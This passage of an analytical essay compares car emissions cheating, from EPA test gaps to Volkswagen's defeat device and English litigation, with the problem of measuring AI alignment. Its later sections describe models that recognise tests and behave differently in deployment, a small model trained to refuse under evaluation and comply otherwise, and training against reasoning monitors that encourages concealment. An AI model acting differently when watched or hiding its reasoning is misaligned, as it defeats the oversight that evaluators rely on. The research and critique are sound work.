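The limits took effect years after Congress's original deadlines. The hydrocarbon limit of 0.41 grams took effect in 1980, five years late, and the carbon monoxide limit of 3.4 grams in 1981, six years late. Even then, EPA let about a third of gasoline cars from 1981 and 1982 emit up to 7.0 grams of carbon monoxide. New cars did not have to meet a limit of 0.4 grams for nitrogen oxides until regulators began to phase in the Tier 1 rules in 1994, 18 years late.

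The table gives federal limits for hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides in grams per mile. The figures up to 1993 come from Chen and colleagues, who give the earliest limits as their equivalents on the 1975 test, so the 1973 hydrocarbon limit appears as 3.0 rather than 3.4, the limit under the test used at the time. The Tier 1 limits and the Tier 2 average for nitrogen oxides come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics.

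| Model years | Hydrocarbons | Nitrogen oxides | Both together | Miles covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1973–74 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 50,000 |
| 1975–76 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 50,000 |
| 1977–79 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 50,000 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 2.0 | 2.41 | 50,000 |
| 1981–93 | 0.41 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 50,000 |
| Tier 1, from 1994 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 50,000 |
| Tier 2, from 2004 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 120,000 |
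| Tier 3, by 2025 | one combined limit | one combined limit | 0.030 | 150,000 |
| Tier 4, by 2032 | one combined limit | one combined limit | 0.015 | 150,000 |

The combined figure falls by a factor of about 400, but the rows are not strictly comparable. The early limits applied to each type of car. From Tier 2 onwards, a manufacturer can sell some dirtier cars if cleaner ones bring down its average, and the Tier 2 row shows the category that exactly matches the required average for nitrogen oxides. Regulators also stopped counting methane among the organic gases from Tier 1 onwards. However, the longer distances in the last column make the later limits stricter than they look, because it is harder for a car to stay under the same limit for 150,000 miles than for 50,000.

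The table also shows that federal limits for gasoline cars hardly changed for more than a decade after 1981, although Chen and colleagues find that the cost of the equipment fell slightly over the same period. The scale left plenty of room for lower limits, but they started to come down again only after California passed its own clean air law in 1988 and Congress amended the federal one in 1990.

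Tier 3 reached its final average of 30 milligrams per mile with 2025 models. Tier 4 is due to lower it in steps, but the current administration's proposed delay would leave the Tier 3 average in place for two more model years.

Lower limits also required better instruments. With the sampling pump from the earlier example, which moves 10 cubic metres a minute, a car that emitted nitrogen oxides at 3.1 grams per mile during the first 505 seconds would leave about 69 parts per million in the bag, and one that emitted 0.015 grams per mile would leave about 0.33. The second concentration is only about six times the annual limit for nitrogen dioxide in city air, which is 0.053 parts per million, so pollution in the room can make up a noticeable part of the sample. An error of 0.05 parts per million in the room-air reading would change the first car's result by less than 0.1%, but the second car's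 by about 15%. To reduce such errors, laboratories have adopted more sensitive analysers, cleaned the air that they mix with the exhaust, and used less of it.

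## How cars passed the test and polluted on the road

For about 25 years after 1972, no car taking the main federal exhaust test had to go faster than 57 miles per hour. Off-cycle emissions are the pollution a car produces in driving conditions outside the official test. A car can meet its limit in the laboratory and exceed it on the road for three reasons. The test may omit some of the conditions in which people drive. The manufacturer may tune the car for the test and let it pollute more in other conditions. Or the car may carry software that detects the test and changes how the engine runs. American regulators encountered all three problems, and a fix for one did not necessarily work for another.

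### Driving that the test left out

In its 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, Congress told EPA to review its tests and make them reflect current driving conditions. The agency already had doubts about the city cycle. A 1990 study by California's air regulator had found much higher emissions, particularly of carbon monoxide, when cars accelerated harder than the cycle required. But nobody had enough data to tell how often drivers did this or how much pollution it caused, according to EPA's *Proposed Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1995).

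In the spring and summer of 1992, EPA, California and the carmakers' trade associations surveyed driving in Baltimore, Spokane, Atlanta and Los Angeles. They used both cars fitted with instruments and "chase cars", which follow other vehicles through traffic. The table compares the city cycle with the results from instrumented cars in the first three cities. Specific power is a rough measure of how hard the engine has to work, and is about twice the speed multiplied by the acceleration.

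| | City cycle | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top speed (mph) | 56.7 | 95.5 |
| Average speed (mph) | 19.6 | 25.9 |
| Highest specific power (mph²/s) | 192 | 723 |
| Average specific power (mph²/s) | 38.6 | 47.0 |

A car traveling at 50 miles per hour and accelerating by 2 miles per hour each second has a specific power of about 200, above the test cycle's maximum. Drivers spent slightly more than 7% of their time above 60 miles per hour, and nearly 13% at combinations of speed and acceleration that the cycle did not include.

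These gaps mattered more because engines polluted at different rates in different conditions. Under heavy load, the computers in essentially all cars injected extra fuel without adding air, which EPA calls commanded enrichment. The extra fuel gave the driver more power and kept the engine and catalytic converter cooler, but there was too little oxygen to burn all of it, so emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons rose. The test never included such loads, so manufacturers had no reason to calibrate their engines to control emissions there.

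To estimate the effect, EPA assembled new cycles from stretches of driving in the survey data and ran recent cars through them. It concluded that a properly working car, once warm, emitted 2.8 grams per mile more carbon monoxide in real driving than on the city cycle, at a time when the limit was 3.4 grams per mile. The gap was 0.083 grams for nitrogen oxides, with a limit of 0.4, and 0.043 grams for hydrocarbons, with a limit of 0.25. Aggressive driving accounted for 58% of the extra carbon monoxide but about a third of the extra nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons. The rest came from the first few minutes of a trip and from fairly ordinary driving, which has more frequent speed changes than the cycle.

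The test also neglected medium-length stops and air conditioning. It included engine-off periods of ten minutes and of at least 12 hours, but in Baltimore nearly 40% of stops lasted between ten minutes and two hours. Within 20 to 30 minutes of the engine being turned off, the converter gets too cool to work well, while the engine is still close to its normal temperature. In EPA's tests, hydrocarbon emissions were seven times as high after a one-hour stop as after a ten-minute one. When eight newer vehicles ran the city cycle in hot-weather conditions, air conditioning added an average of 0.205 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides, about half the limit.

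EPA responded by proposing a Supplemental Federal Test Procedure in 1995, with three more test cycles. One, US06, covers hard acceleration and speeds up to about 80 miles per hour. Another represents the minutes after the driver starts the car, and the third repeats the stabilised phase of the city test. Cars would run those last two with the air conditioning on. EPA expected the changes to cut hydrocarbon emissions from cars and light trucks by 8%, carbon monoxide by 18% and nitrogen oxides by 14% once drivers had replaced all their older vehicles. The agency published the final version in October 1996. EPA's *Final Rule for Final Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* covers aggressive driving, rapid changes of speed, driving after a start and air conditioning, among other things. EPA dropped the proposed requirement for stops of up to an hour.

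EPA thought manufacturers could control the vast majority of emissions from aggressive driving by reprogramming the engine computer, without new hardware. If so, these emissions had been high largely because no test had covered them. The agency also considered replacing the old test, which would have been simpler in the long run. It decided against this because a new test would have changed the strictness of limits that California and the northeastern states were then working on.

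The supplementary test extended the range of regulated driving conditions but still left some conditions outside it. Some feared that engines would lose 2 to 10% of their power without enrichment. EPA replied that manufacturers would have to curtail enrichment only within the speeds and accelerations of the US06 cycle, so they could still use it beyond them. The law already banned defeat devices, which are parts or programs that weaken a vehicle's emission controls in normal use but not in the test. But in the same 1995 document, EPA asked whether computers had become so sophisticated that it should replace this ban with a broader rule requiring proportional control of emissions in conditions outside the tests. Within three years, it was in a dispute with truck engine makers over almost the same issue.

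### Truck engines that saved fuel on the highway

In October 1998, seven manufacturers agreed to settle claims that they had sold 1.3 million heavy diesel engines with defeat devices. According to the EPA, the engines passed the test but turned off their emission controls during highway driving, where they emitted up to three times the allowed level of nitrogen oxides.

The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the laboratory test imitated stop-and-go city driving, while the engines had a fuel-saving mode for highway speeds. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Cary Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2015) adds that the computers allegedly switched to this mode only after the truck had been on the road for some time.

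Carol Browner, who ran EPA, said the companies had programmed the engine "so that it knew when it was being tested", according to Transport Topics' *EPA Fines Engine Makers*. The companies denied breaking any law. They also felt betrayed because they believed the agency had known about their designs (Transport Topics, *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*). The settlement did not resolve the disagreement. An engine programmed to save fuel after several minutes of steady cruising can pass a test without detecting it, as long as the test contains no long cruise. On that reading, the manufacturers had tuned their engines very closely to the test rather than programmed them to recognise it, as Browner claimed.

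The pollution was the same on either reading. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash put the excess at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides. They cite an estimate that another 65 million cars a year would have produced roughly as much, and write that the excess may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths.

The companies paid $83.4 million in penalties, and EPA's *Cummins Engine Company Diesel Engine Clean Air Act Settlement* puts their total spending at more than $1 billion. They also agreed to meet the 2004 limits by October 2002, 15 months early. The most useful change for later regulation was a "not-to-exceed" limit, which caps emissions at 1.25 times the laboratory standard across a broad range of engine speeds and loads instead of averaging them over a prescribed drive. An engine that ran clean in the city test but dirty on a long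 cruise would violate this limit.

### What Volkswagen's software did

Intent is harder to dispute in the case of Volkswagen's diesel cars. From model year 2009 to 2015, the company sold them in the United States with software that recognised the laboratory test. According to EPA's notice of violation, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These inputs can reveal a test because, on a dynamometer, the wheels turn but nobody steers, and the speed follows a schedule that EPA publishes. When the inputs matched the test, the software ran the emission controls in full. At other times, it switched to a second set of instructions that made them much less effective.

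On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The limit was 0.07 grams per mile, so they emitted up to about 2.8 grams per mile, nearly as much as the 3.1 grams the law allowed in 1973.

The cars had equipment that could cut nitrogen oxide emissions enough to pass the test. Older models trapped the gases in the exhaust system, and some newer ones broke them down with urea. Both methods added to running costs, because the trap needed extra fuel to clear itself and the urea system needed its tank refilled. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports high emissions on the road from both designs.

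Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 while working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. The university had already developed a portable measurement system for trucks as a result of the 1998 settlements. Such a system rides in or on the vehicle and connects to the tailpipe. It measures the exhaust flow and the concentration of each pollutant every second, and multiplying the two gives the mass of each pollutant. Dividing the total mass by the distance driven gives grams per mile, the same quantity a laboratory reports.

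The team drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, from a different manufacturer, generally stayed at or below the limit, so the instruments or the roads were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high emissions. Yet both Volkswagens passed when California's regulators tested them in the laboratory.

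Volkswagen blamed technical problems and began a recall in December 2014 to update the software. California tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much on the road. The company admitted to the defeat device only in September 2015, after the regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. It had put such software in 11 million vehicles worldwide and has so far paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, an article in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

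### Why one repair was not enough

If cars pollute more on the road than in the laboratory, a regulator can publish an extra driving cycle. This fills the gap if the old test only left out fast driving. If a manufacturer has tuned its engines to the old test, it will tune them to the new one as well, so emissions will fall in the added conditions but perhaps nowhere else. A limit that covers a wide range of conditions works better against tuning, because there is no single drive to tune for. If the car detects tests, a new cycle may change nothing, since the manufacturer can program the software to recognise that cycle too. Some AI models can also recognise tests, although nobody has to program them to do it.

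Regulators therefore had to make the test harder to recognise. Within days of accusing Volkswagen, EPA told manufacturers in writing that it was adding evaluations to look for defeat devices, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported. The agency did not tell them exactly what the evaluations would be.

This testing later uncovered a large case that the standard procedure had missed, involving Cummins, one of the seven companies in the 1998 settlements. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins to Spend $2 billion in 'Defeat Device' Settlement* (2024) describes a $1.675 billion settlement with EPA and California and a recall of more than 600,000 Ram pickup trucks. In 1998 no company's fine was more than $25 million. It is hard to know how many other manufacturers the new tests have deterred.

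### Europe puts the test on the road

The European Union went further and made on-road measurement a condition of approval. It had been planning this before the Volkswagen scandal, and national governments agreed on the numerical limits in October 2015, a few weeks after the scandal broke. Since September 2017, newly approved models have had to pass a Real Driving Emissions test as well as a laboratory test. A driver takes the car, fitted with portable instruments, onto public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, split roughly equally between town, country and motorway. The rules set bounds on temperature, altitude and driving style but don't prescribe a fixed speed trace, so engineers have no particular drive to tune for and software has much less to identify the test by.

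Regulators allow a car to emit more on the road than in the laboratory. They multiply the laboratory limit by a conformity factor, and the car's road emissions must stay below the result. Under the Euro 6 rules, in force since the middle of the last decade, the laboratory limit on nitrogen oxides for a diesel car is 80 milligrams per kilometre, or about 0.13 grams per mile.

| Newly approved models from | Conformity factor | Diesel car's allowance on the road (mg/km) |
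| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

Part of the original factor gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars. The rest was a margin for the uncertainty of portable instruments, and regulators reduced this margin as the instruments improved. The margin does not cover real variation in a car's emissions between trips.

Critics saw the factor as permission to break the limit. Paris, Brussels and Madrid went to court, arguing that the European Commission had in effect raised a limit that only the EU's legislators could change. A lower EU court agreed in 2018. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because it found that the cities had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the factor of 2.1 was lawful. Because the concession was a number, its opponents could state exactly how much extra pollution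 it allowed, and regulators could reduce it on a schedule.

The next set of rules, Euro 7, has applied to newly approved models since 29 November 2026 and will apply to every new car a year later, according to The Portugal Brief's *From 29 November, Europe Starts Counting the Particles* (2026). For cars, it keeps the Euro 6 limits on exhaust gases. Most of the new requirements are limits on particles from brakes and tyres and minimum standards for battery durability in electric cars.

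Euro 7 also requires vehicles to monitor themselves continuously, as AusztriaHirek.hu's *Életbe lépnek az Euro 7-es környezetvédelmi szabályok* (2026) notes. This could make it harder to cheat by detecting tests, because the car would record its emissions all the time, not only during a test. But the manufacturer supplies the sensors and the software that reads them, so regulators will still need their own instruments to check the records.

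### What the law counts as a defeat device

Around 1.6 million claimants in an English lawsuit over nitrogen oxides allege that manufacturers fitted their diesel cars with defeat devices. Europe's on-road test did not apply to most of these cars. The first main trial examined sample vehicles built between 2012 and 2017 by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. According to the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the official summary of a judgment of 10 July 2026, both sides accept that these cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits outside the laboratory test. The claimants could not win just by showing that a car exceeded 80 milligrams per kilometre on the road, so the case depended on the definition of a defeat device.

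The claimants argued that the ban on defeat devices covered any engine setting that led to higher emissions outside the test, while the manufacturers argued that it covered only devices that detected the test. The judge, Sara Cockerill, agreed with the manufacturers and held that a defeat device must be intended to make the controls work differently when it senses a test. Under her reading, a manufacturer can tune a car for the test without using a defeat device, however much the car pollutes on the road, as long as the car does not detect the test.

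She dismissed every allegation against Ford, Renault and Nissan, and all but one each against Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, according to *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Clifford Chance. She also declined to follow a 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that has influenced European courts. The software in that case reduced exhaust gas recirculation, which limits nitrogen oxides, when the air was colder than 15 °C or warmer than 33 °C. Because such temperatures are normal in Europe, the EU court treated the software as a defeat device, regardless of whether it was designed to detect a test. The same software could therefore be lawful in England and unlawful in the EU.

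The English judgment also shows a limit to what measurement can prove. Cockerill found that most of the allegations would fail even if the broader definition were right. The claimants would have to show that a particular setting had made the emission controls less effective, and she found none of the methods for isolating its effect on nitrogen oxides entirely satisfactory. An instrument can measure how much gas leaves the tailpipe, but not how much of it is due to one setting in the engine's software. A limit on what a car emits on the road avoids this problem, because the regulator does not need to know why the car exceeded it.

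The litigation is unfinished. In October Cockerill refused the claimants permission to appeal, so they would have to apply directly to the Court of Appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Their lawyers intend to do so (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). Mercedes-Benz has told a London court that customers whose cars had defeat devices suffered no loss and that it therefore owes them nothing (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

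### Is the performance standard at fault?

Coglianese argues that the Volkswagen case revealed a weakness in performance standards in general. These standards let firms choose how to reach a required result. That freedom is useful only if firms do reach the result, and regulators can usually check this only through a test. Firms can then use the same freedom to pass the test without serving the rule's purpose. He sees the truck engine and Volkswagen cases as instances of the same pattern, and he and Nash argue that EPA could readily have anticipated the Volkswagen case from the truck engine case.

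Some economic research suggests that a standard can itself give firms a reason to cheat. Reynaert and Sallee, in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies*, estimate that a corrective policy, which is meant to make firms account for harm such as pollution, roughly triples what a single firm gains by gaming when all its competitors are honest. The honest firms bear the cost of complying, which gives the cheating firm an advantage it would not have without the policy.

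Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, asks governments to compare each kind of rule with its alternatives and to pay close attention to how they would enforce it. He does not conclude that they should abandon performance standards. In *The Regulatory Review*, he accepts that gaming and fraud can occur under any kind of regulation, though he thinks the nature of performance standards may make some failures more likely.

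The Volkswagen case supports that concession. A design standard requiring every diesel to carry equipment for removing nitrogen oxides would not have stopped the fraud, because the cars already carried it and would have passed an inspection for it. Measurements of the cars' emissions exposed the fraud, and emissions are what a performance standard regulates.

Outside researchers could also make this measurement without Volkswagen's permission or source code. They measured the same gas as EPA, in units directly comparable with the legal limit, so they did not have to persuade anyone to accept a new definition of pollution. No plausible instrument error could explain a difference of a factor of 15 or more.

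Coglianese makes a good case that the fraud took far too long to discover. The first of the cars went on sale about six years before the researchers published their results, and he finds it shocking that regulators learned of the problem only because a small non-profit group paid for tests of two Volkswagens. The common unit made it possible to catch the fraud, but did not ensure that anyone would check for it. The portable instruments had existed for years, and regulators could have used them on ordinary diesel cars much earlier.

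The case seems to be a stronger argument for measuring cars in use than for giving up numerical limits. But that argument depends on anyone with the right instrument being able to measure a car's exhaust outside a test. It would be much weaker for a property that people could observe only in a test.

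## Why alignment has no agreed unit

Researchers caught Volkswagen because anyone with the right instrument could measure its cars on the road. People can watch a model in ordinary use, but alignment is harder to observe because its definition also covers what the model would do in situations that have not yet arisen. The argument that alignment is hard to measure has four premises: people disagree about what to measure, alignment is a disposition that may never show in behavior, there is no physical total to check a score against, and a model can change its behavior when tested. Car regulators faced weaker versions of some of these problems. None of the four rules out a unit on its own, but it is hard to solve all of them at once.

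### Aligned with what?

If a man asks an AI model to move all his savings into one company's shares, the model could follow his instruction, serve his intention of getting richer, or protect his interest in not losing everything. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of five possible targets for alignment: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A model can do well on one target and badly on another. Großmann also cites work by Jha and colleagues showing that improving one kind of alignment can make another worse.

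Whether an AI system counts as aligned may also depend on when someone asks. Großmann imagines a system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. People at the time would reasonably have called this aligned. If transformers later caused severe harm, a definition based on consequences would reclassify the same act as misaligned decades later. Großmann therefore wants the target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known. Even then the target may move, because using AI every day may change what people want from it, whereas driving a car doesn't change what a gram means.

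The same problem arises in narrow tasks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates three things that researchers often combine into one measure of success: whether an AI agent handled the task, whether it followed the policy it was given, and whether it was right to commit to the final step. An agent that refunds a customer against company rules has handled the task but broken the policy. Automatic scores and AI judges may track these three things differently, but earlier research treated both as more or less accurate measures of the same thing.

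Lawmakers could settle much of this disagreement by decree. Emissions law, for example, counts all nitrogen oxides by convention as if they were nitrogen dioxide. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a sequence from social science in which researchers turn a loose background concept into a precise one before they build an instrument and take measurements. A legislature could supply the precise concept, for instance by defining misalignment as any action outside a written list of permissions. Großmann accepts that people can specify narrow targets like this. The disagreement is therefore a much greater obstacle to a unit for alignment as a whole than to units for particular kinds of misbehaviour.

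### A disposition that may never show itself

Alignment is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A fragile glass is one that would break if someone dropped it, even if nobody ever does, and a manufacturer can test for fragility by dropping a few glasses from the same batch. Copies of a model are even more alike than glasses, so results from testing one copy should apply to the others. But some of the conditions that matter most are difficult to create for a test, because they involve giving the model far more power than anyone has given it, such as control of a company's finances or a country's electricity grid.

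A polluting car emits gas whenever its engine runs, but a model inclined to seize control might try only when it had a real chance of success. Researchers can put a model in charge of a simulated company, but then they have to argue that it would behave the same way in a real one.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to humans losing control of AI, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently rated how well each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole property, and applied outside the experiment. They gave no study a high rating for applying outside the experiment. They judged strategic deception "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the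 evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

The models in these studies date from mid-2025 at the latest, so the findings are weak evidence of how current models behave. The problem with method is likely to last longer. Uuk and colleagues write that highly realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible under responsible research practices. Engineers can crash a real car to test its safety, but nobody should give a model control of a real electricity grid to test whether it would give that control back.

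An alignment limit would also have to control a different statistic from exhaust limits, which mostly concern averages because a few dirty miles matter little if the rest are clean. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research has to bound the worst outcomes and show what a system cannot be made to do. By that standard, if a system passes 99.9% of cases, the 0.1% it fails are more informative than the score.

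### No total to check against

If two laboratories disagree about the exhaust from the same drive, at least one is wrong, but two alignment tests that give different results for the same model may both be right, because they may be measuring different things. *The Benchmark Trap* similarly contrasts AI benchmarks with rulers or scales, describing benchmarks as indirect measures of abstract ideas that have no definite metric.

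Perrier uses representational measurement theory to describe more exactly what is missing. In this theory, measuring means assigning numbers to things so that relations among the numbers match relations among the things. Mass easily meets this condition. If one stone outweighs a second on a balance, and the second outweighs a third, the first outweighs the third. Two stones on the same pan weigh as much as their masses added together.

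Even ranking models by alignment is difficult. If one model deceives users less often than another but exceeds its permissions more often, neither is more aligned until somebody decides how much each fault counts, and reasonable people may disagree. Adding up alignment across models is harder still, because a group of models may behave differently from its members, whereas a city can add up the emissions of its cars. Großmann cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria.

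Ranking one model above another requires only an ordering, but demanding a 90% cut, as Congress did for vehicle emissions in 1970, requires a scale with a true zero, where half the value means half as much of what is being measured. AI safety benchmarks seldom have such a scale. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 relied mainly or wholly on the share of responses that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Even on a severity scale from 1 to 5, it is often unclear whether the step from 1 to 2 represents as much harm as the step from 4 to 5.

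### The thing measured can respond

A model can come to react to tests without anyone programming it to, because training may leave it sensitive to features that happen to distinguish tests from real use. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines a model as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal correlated with testing.

This definition covers both a model that pursues a different aim when it is not being watched and one that has only come to rely on the tidy formatting of test questions. Neither case requires anything like human intent. The two models can behave the same way in a test, so the test cannot distinguish them.

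### Two models, one score

Let T be the full record of a test, meaning every prompt and every response. Suppose models A and B are equally likely to produce any given record. Any score calculated from T then has the same distribution for both models. If A and B behave differently outside the test, neither a better formula nor repeating the same test can detect the difference.

Santos-Grueiro proves a version of this under three assumptions: testers see only a finite set of interactions, the range of possible models includes some that vary their behaviour with cues about testing, and at least two of these models behave identically in the tests but differently outside them. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, and Santos-Grueiro does not present it as a universal impossibility. Such models can exist, but the theorem does not establish whether ordinary training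 produces them.

In a simulation that illustrates the problem, an agent has to cross a ten-by-ten grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails surround a bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, while another avoids it when there are plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut through it. Santos-Grueiro ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting.

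| Failure rate | In testing | In deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Agent that relies on guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output a "refuse" label when its instructions described an evaluation and a "comply" label when they described deployment. On new prompts with the exact instructions from training, it was right every time. With reworded instructions, it was right in only 459 of 2,880 cases and output "comply" only once. This proves that a model can switch in this way, but this model had to be trained to do so, and the switch was fragile.

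*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how many tests it takes to find rarely triggered bad behaviour when testers see only a model's outputs. One of its examples is a self-driving car that testers have rarely driven in snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows all the time. If a share ε of test inputs triggers the behaviour, a tester who samples at random needs 1/ε tests on average to find it once, and about ln(1/η)/ε tests to find it with probability 1 − η. A 95% chance of finding it therefore takes about 3,000 tests if one input in 1,000 triggers it, and about three million if one in a million does.

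A clean result before then says little. Let δ be the share of inputs in real use that trigger the behaviour, L the extra harm each one causes on a scale from 0 to 1, and m the number of tests. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one and shows that, for at least one of them, any method of estimating the real risk has an average error of at least

δL(1 − ε)^m / 4

If the trigger appears in one in 10,000 test inputs but in half of real inputs, and L is 1, the true risk is 0 for the safe model and at least 0.5 for the unsafe one. After 1,000 tests, the bound is still 0.11. These are worst-case results, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical models contain hidden triggers.

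The mathematics also suggests a partial remedy, which is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. If a model cannot tell the two apart, its behaviour cannot depend on the difference. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I), where I is the amount of information the model has about which one it is in, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If testers could reduce I to 0.005 nats, the probability of any action could be at most 10 percentage points higher in use than in testing.

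That guarantee would be valuable against common misbehaviour but almost useless against an action that should happen less than once in a million uses. Having real power is also a cue that testers cannot easily remove or fake, so a model that would misbehave only when it controlled a real electricity grid might pass every disguised test.

### What access to a model's internals would add

A programmer who read Volkswagen's source code could have found the instructions that recognised the test. AI developers have all the numbers that determine how their models behave, but nobody can yet read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code. Interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, adds evidence beyond the model's outputs. Two models with identical outputs may still differ internally, and a score based on those differences could distinguish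 them.

Srivastava analyses one such tool, a probe, which reads a model's internal activity and guesses whether a hidden condition is on or off. Probes make mistakes, but a tester who knows how often can correct for them:

p = (q − (1 − a)) / (a + b − 1)

Here p is the true share of cases in which the condition is on, and q is the share the probe flags. The probe correctly clears a share a of the cases in which the condition is off and correctly flags a share b of those in which it is on. Suppose the probe flags 7% of conversations, with a at 95% and b at 90%. The corrected estimate of p is then 2.4%. If a is one percentage point lower, at 94%, the estimate falls by about half, to 1.2%.

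To measure a probe's accuracy, researchers need cases where they already know whether the hidden condition is on. They can create these by training a model to misbehave, as Santos-Grueiro did, but a probe that detects a planted fault may miss one that arose on its own. The method also needs samples from real use, which do not exist before release. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that a particular internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than a superficial habit. If developers train models to satisfy a probe, Goodhart's law applies to the probe too. Großmann cites research on a related method, monitoring a model's written reasoning, which found that training against the monitor can encourage concealment.

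Even with full access to a model, proving that it is aligned may not be a practical alternative to measurement. Großmann summarises a result by Agarwal that deciding whether a model has a given alignment property across all its inputs is NP-hard for simple networks, so no known method is fast in every case. For systems that can carry out any computation, no general method exists. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no verifier can at once pass only aligned systems, pass all of them, and finish in a reasonable time. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that such barriers remain even if the law tolerates a small rate of error.

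These results matter less for a legal limit than they may seem to. They rule out a certificate that covers every possible system and situation. Similar results hold for ordinary software, and engineers still prove useful things about particular programs. Emissions regulation has never relied on such a certificate either. An emissions test estimates a quantity under stated conditions, and regulators decide whether the estimate is good enough.

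### The Alignment Quality Index

Some researchers have proposed units anyway. In *Beyond Refusals*, Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025) propose the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which they measure inside the model. They start with 10,000 short prompts, half safe and half unsafe. The safe prompts come from a general-knowledge benchmark and include questions such as who discovered penicillin. The unsafe ones ask for things like racist jokes or ways to launder money.

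As the model processes each prompt and a response to it, its layers produce long lists of numbers. The method combines these lists into one, giving more weight to the layers that best separate safe from unsafe, so that each example becomes a point in a space with many dimensions. The index measures how far apart the safe and unsafe points lie. It combines two standard measures of clustering:

AQI = λ × (1/XBI) + (1 − λ) × CHI

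XBI, the Xie–Beni index, is the average squared distance from each point to the centre of its cluster, divided by the squared distance between the two centres. CHI, the Calinski–Harabasz index, compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them, and increases with the number of points. The weight λ is normally 0.5.

With two clusters of equal size and n points in all, CHI is exactly (n − 2)/4 times 1/XBI, so the two parts of the index are less different than they look. For 1,000 points, CHI is 249.5 times as large as 1/XBI and makes up nearly all of the total. Doubling the number of points also roughly doubles the raw index, even if the clusters stay in place. Borah and colleagues rescale their published scores to run from 0 to 1, and a regulator would have to specify both the rescaling and the number of prompts.

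The evidence comes from variants of one model, Llama-2-7B. The index scores for three kinds of training were 0.85, 0.78 and 0.65, which roughly matched the scores that AI judges gave the models' answers. When the researchers made the model's word choice more random, the index changed less than the judges' scores did. It fell from 0.84 to 0.81, while one judge's score fell from 0.82 to 0.42. The index also dropped from 0.85 to 0.68 after further training on ordinary conversations, although the judges' scores barely changed. Borah and colleagues interpret this drop as an early warning, but it could equally be a false alarm, since they do not show that the model's behaviour later got worse.

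A fourth score came from retesting the first model with hostile prompts. Its score fell by more than half, to 0.40, although the model had not changed, so the index depends heavily on which prompts the tester chooses.

The deeper problem is that the separation may not measure alignment. The clusters may partly reflect topic and vocabulary, since trivia questions and requests for racist jokes differ in these as well as in safety. Even a perfect separation would show only that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, not that it would refuse the harmful ones. Großmann cites West and Aydin's argument that a sharper distinction between good and bad may make it easier for an attacker to reverse the model's behaviour.

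### Ethical entropy

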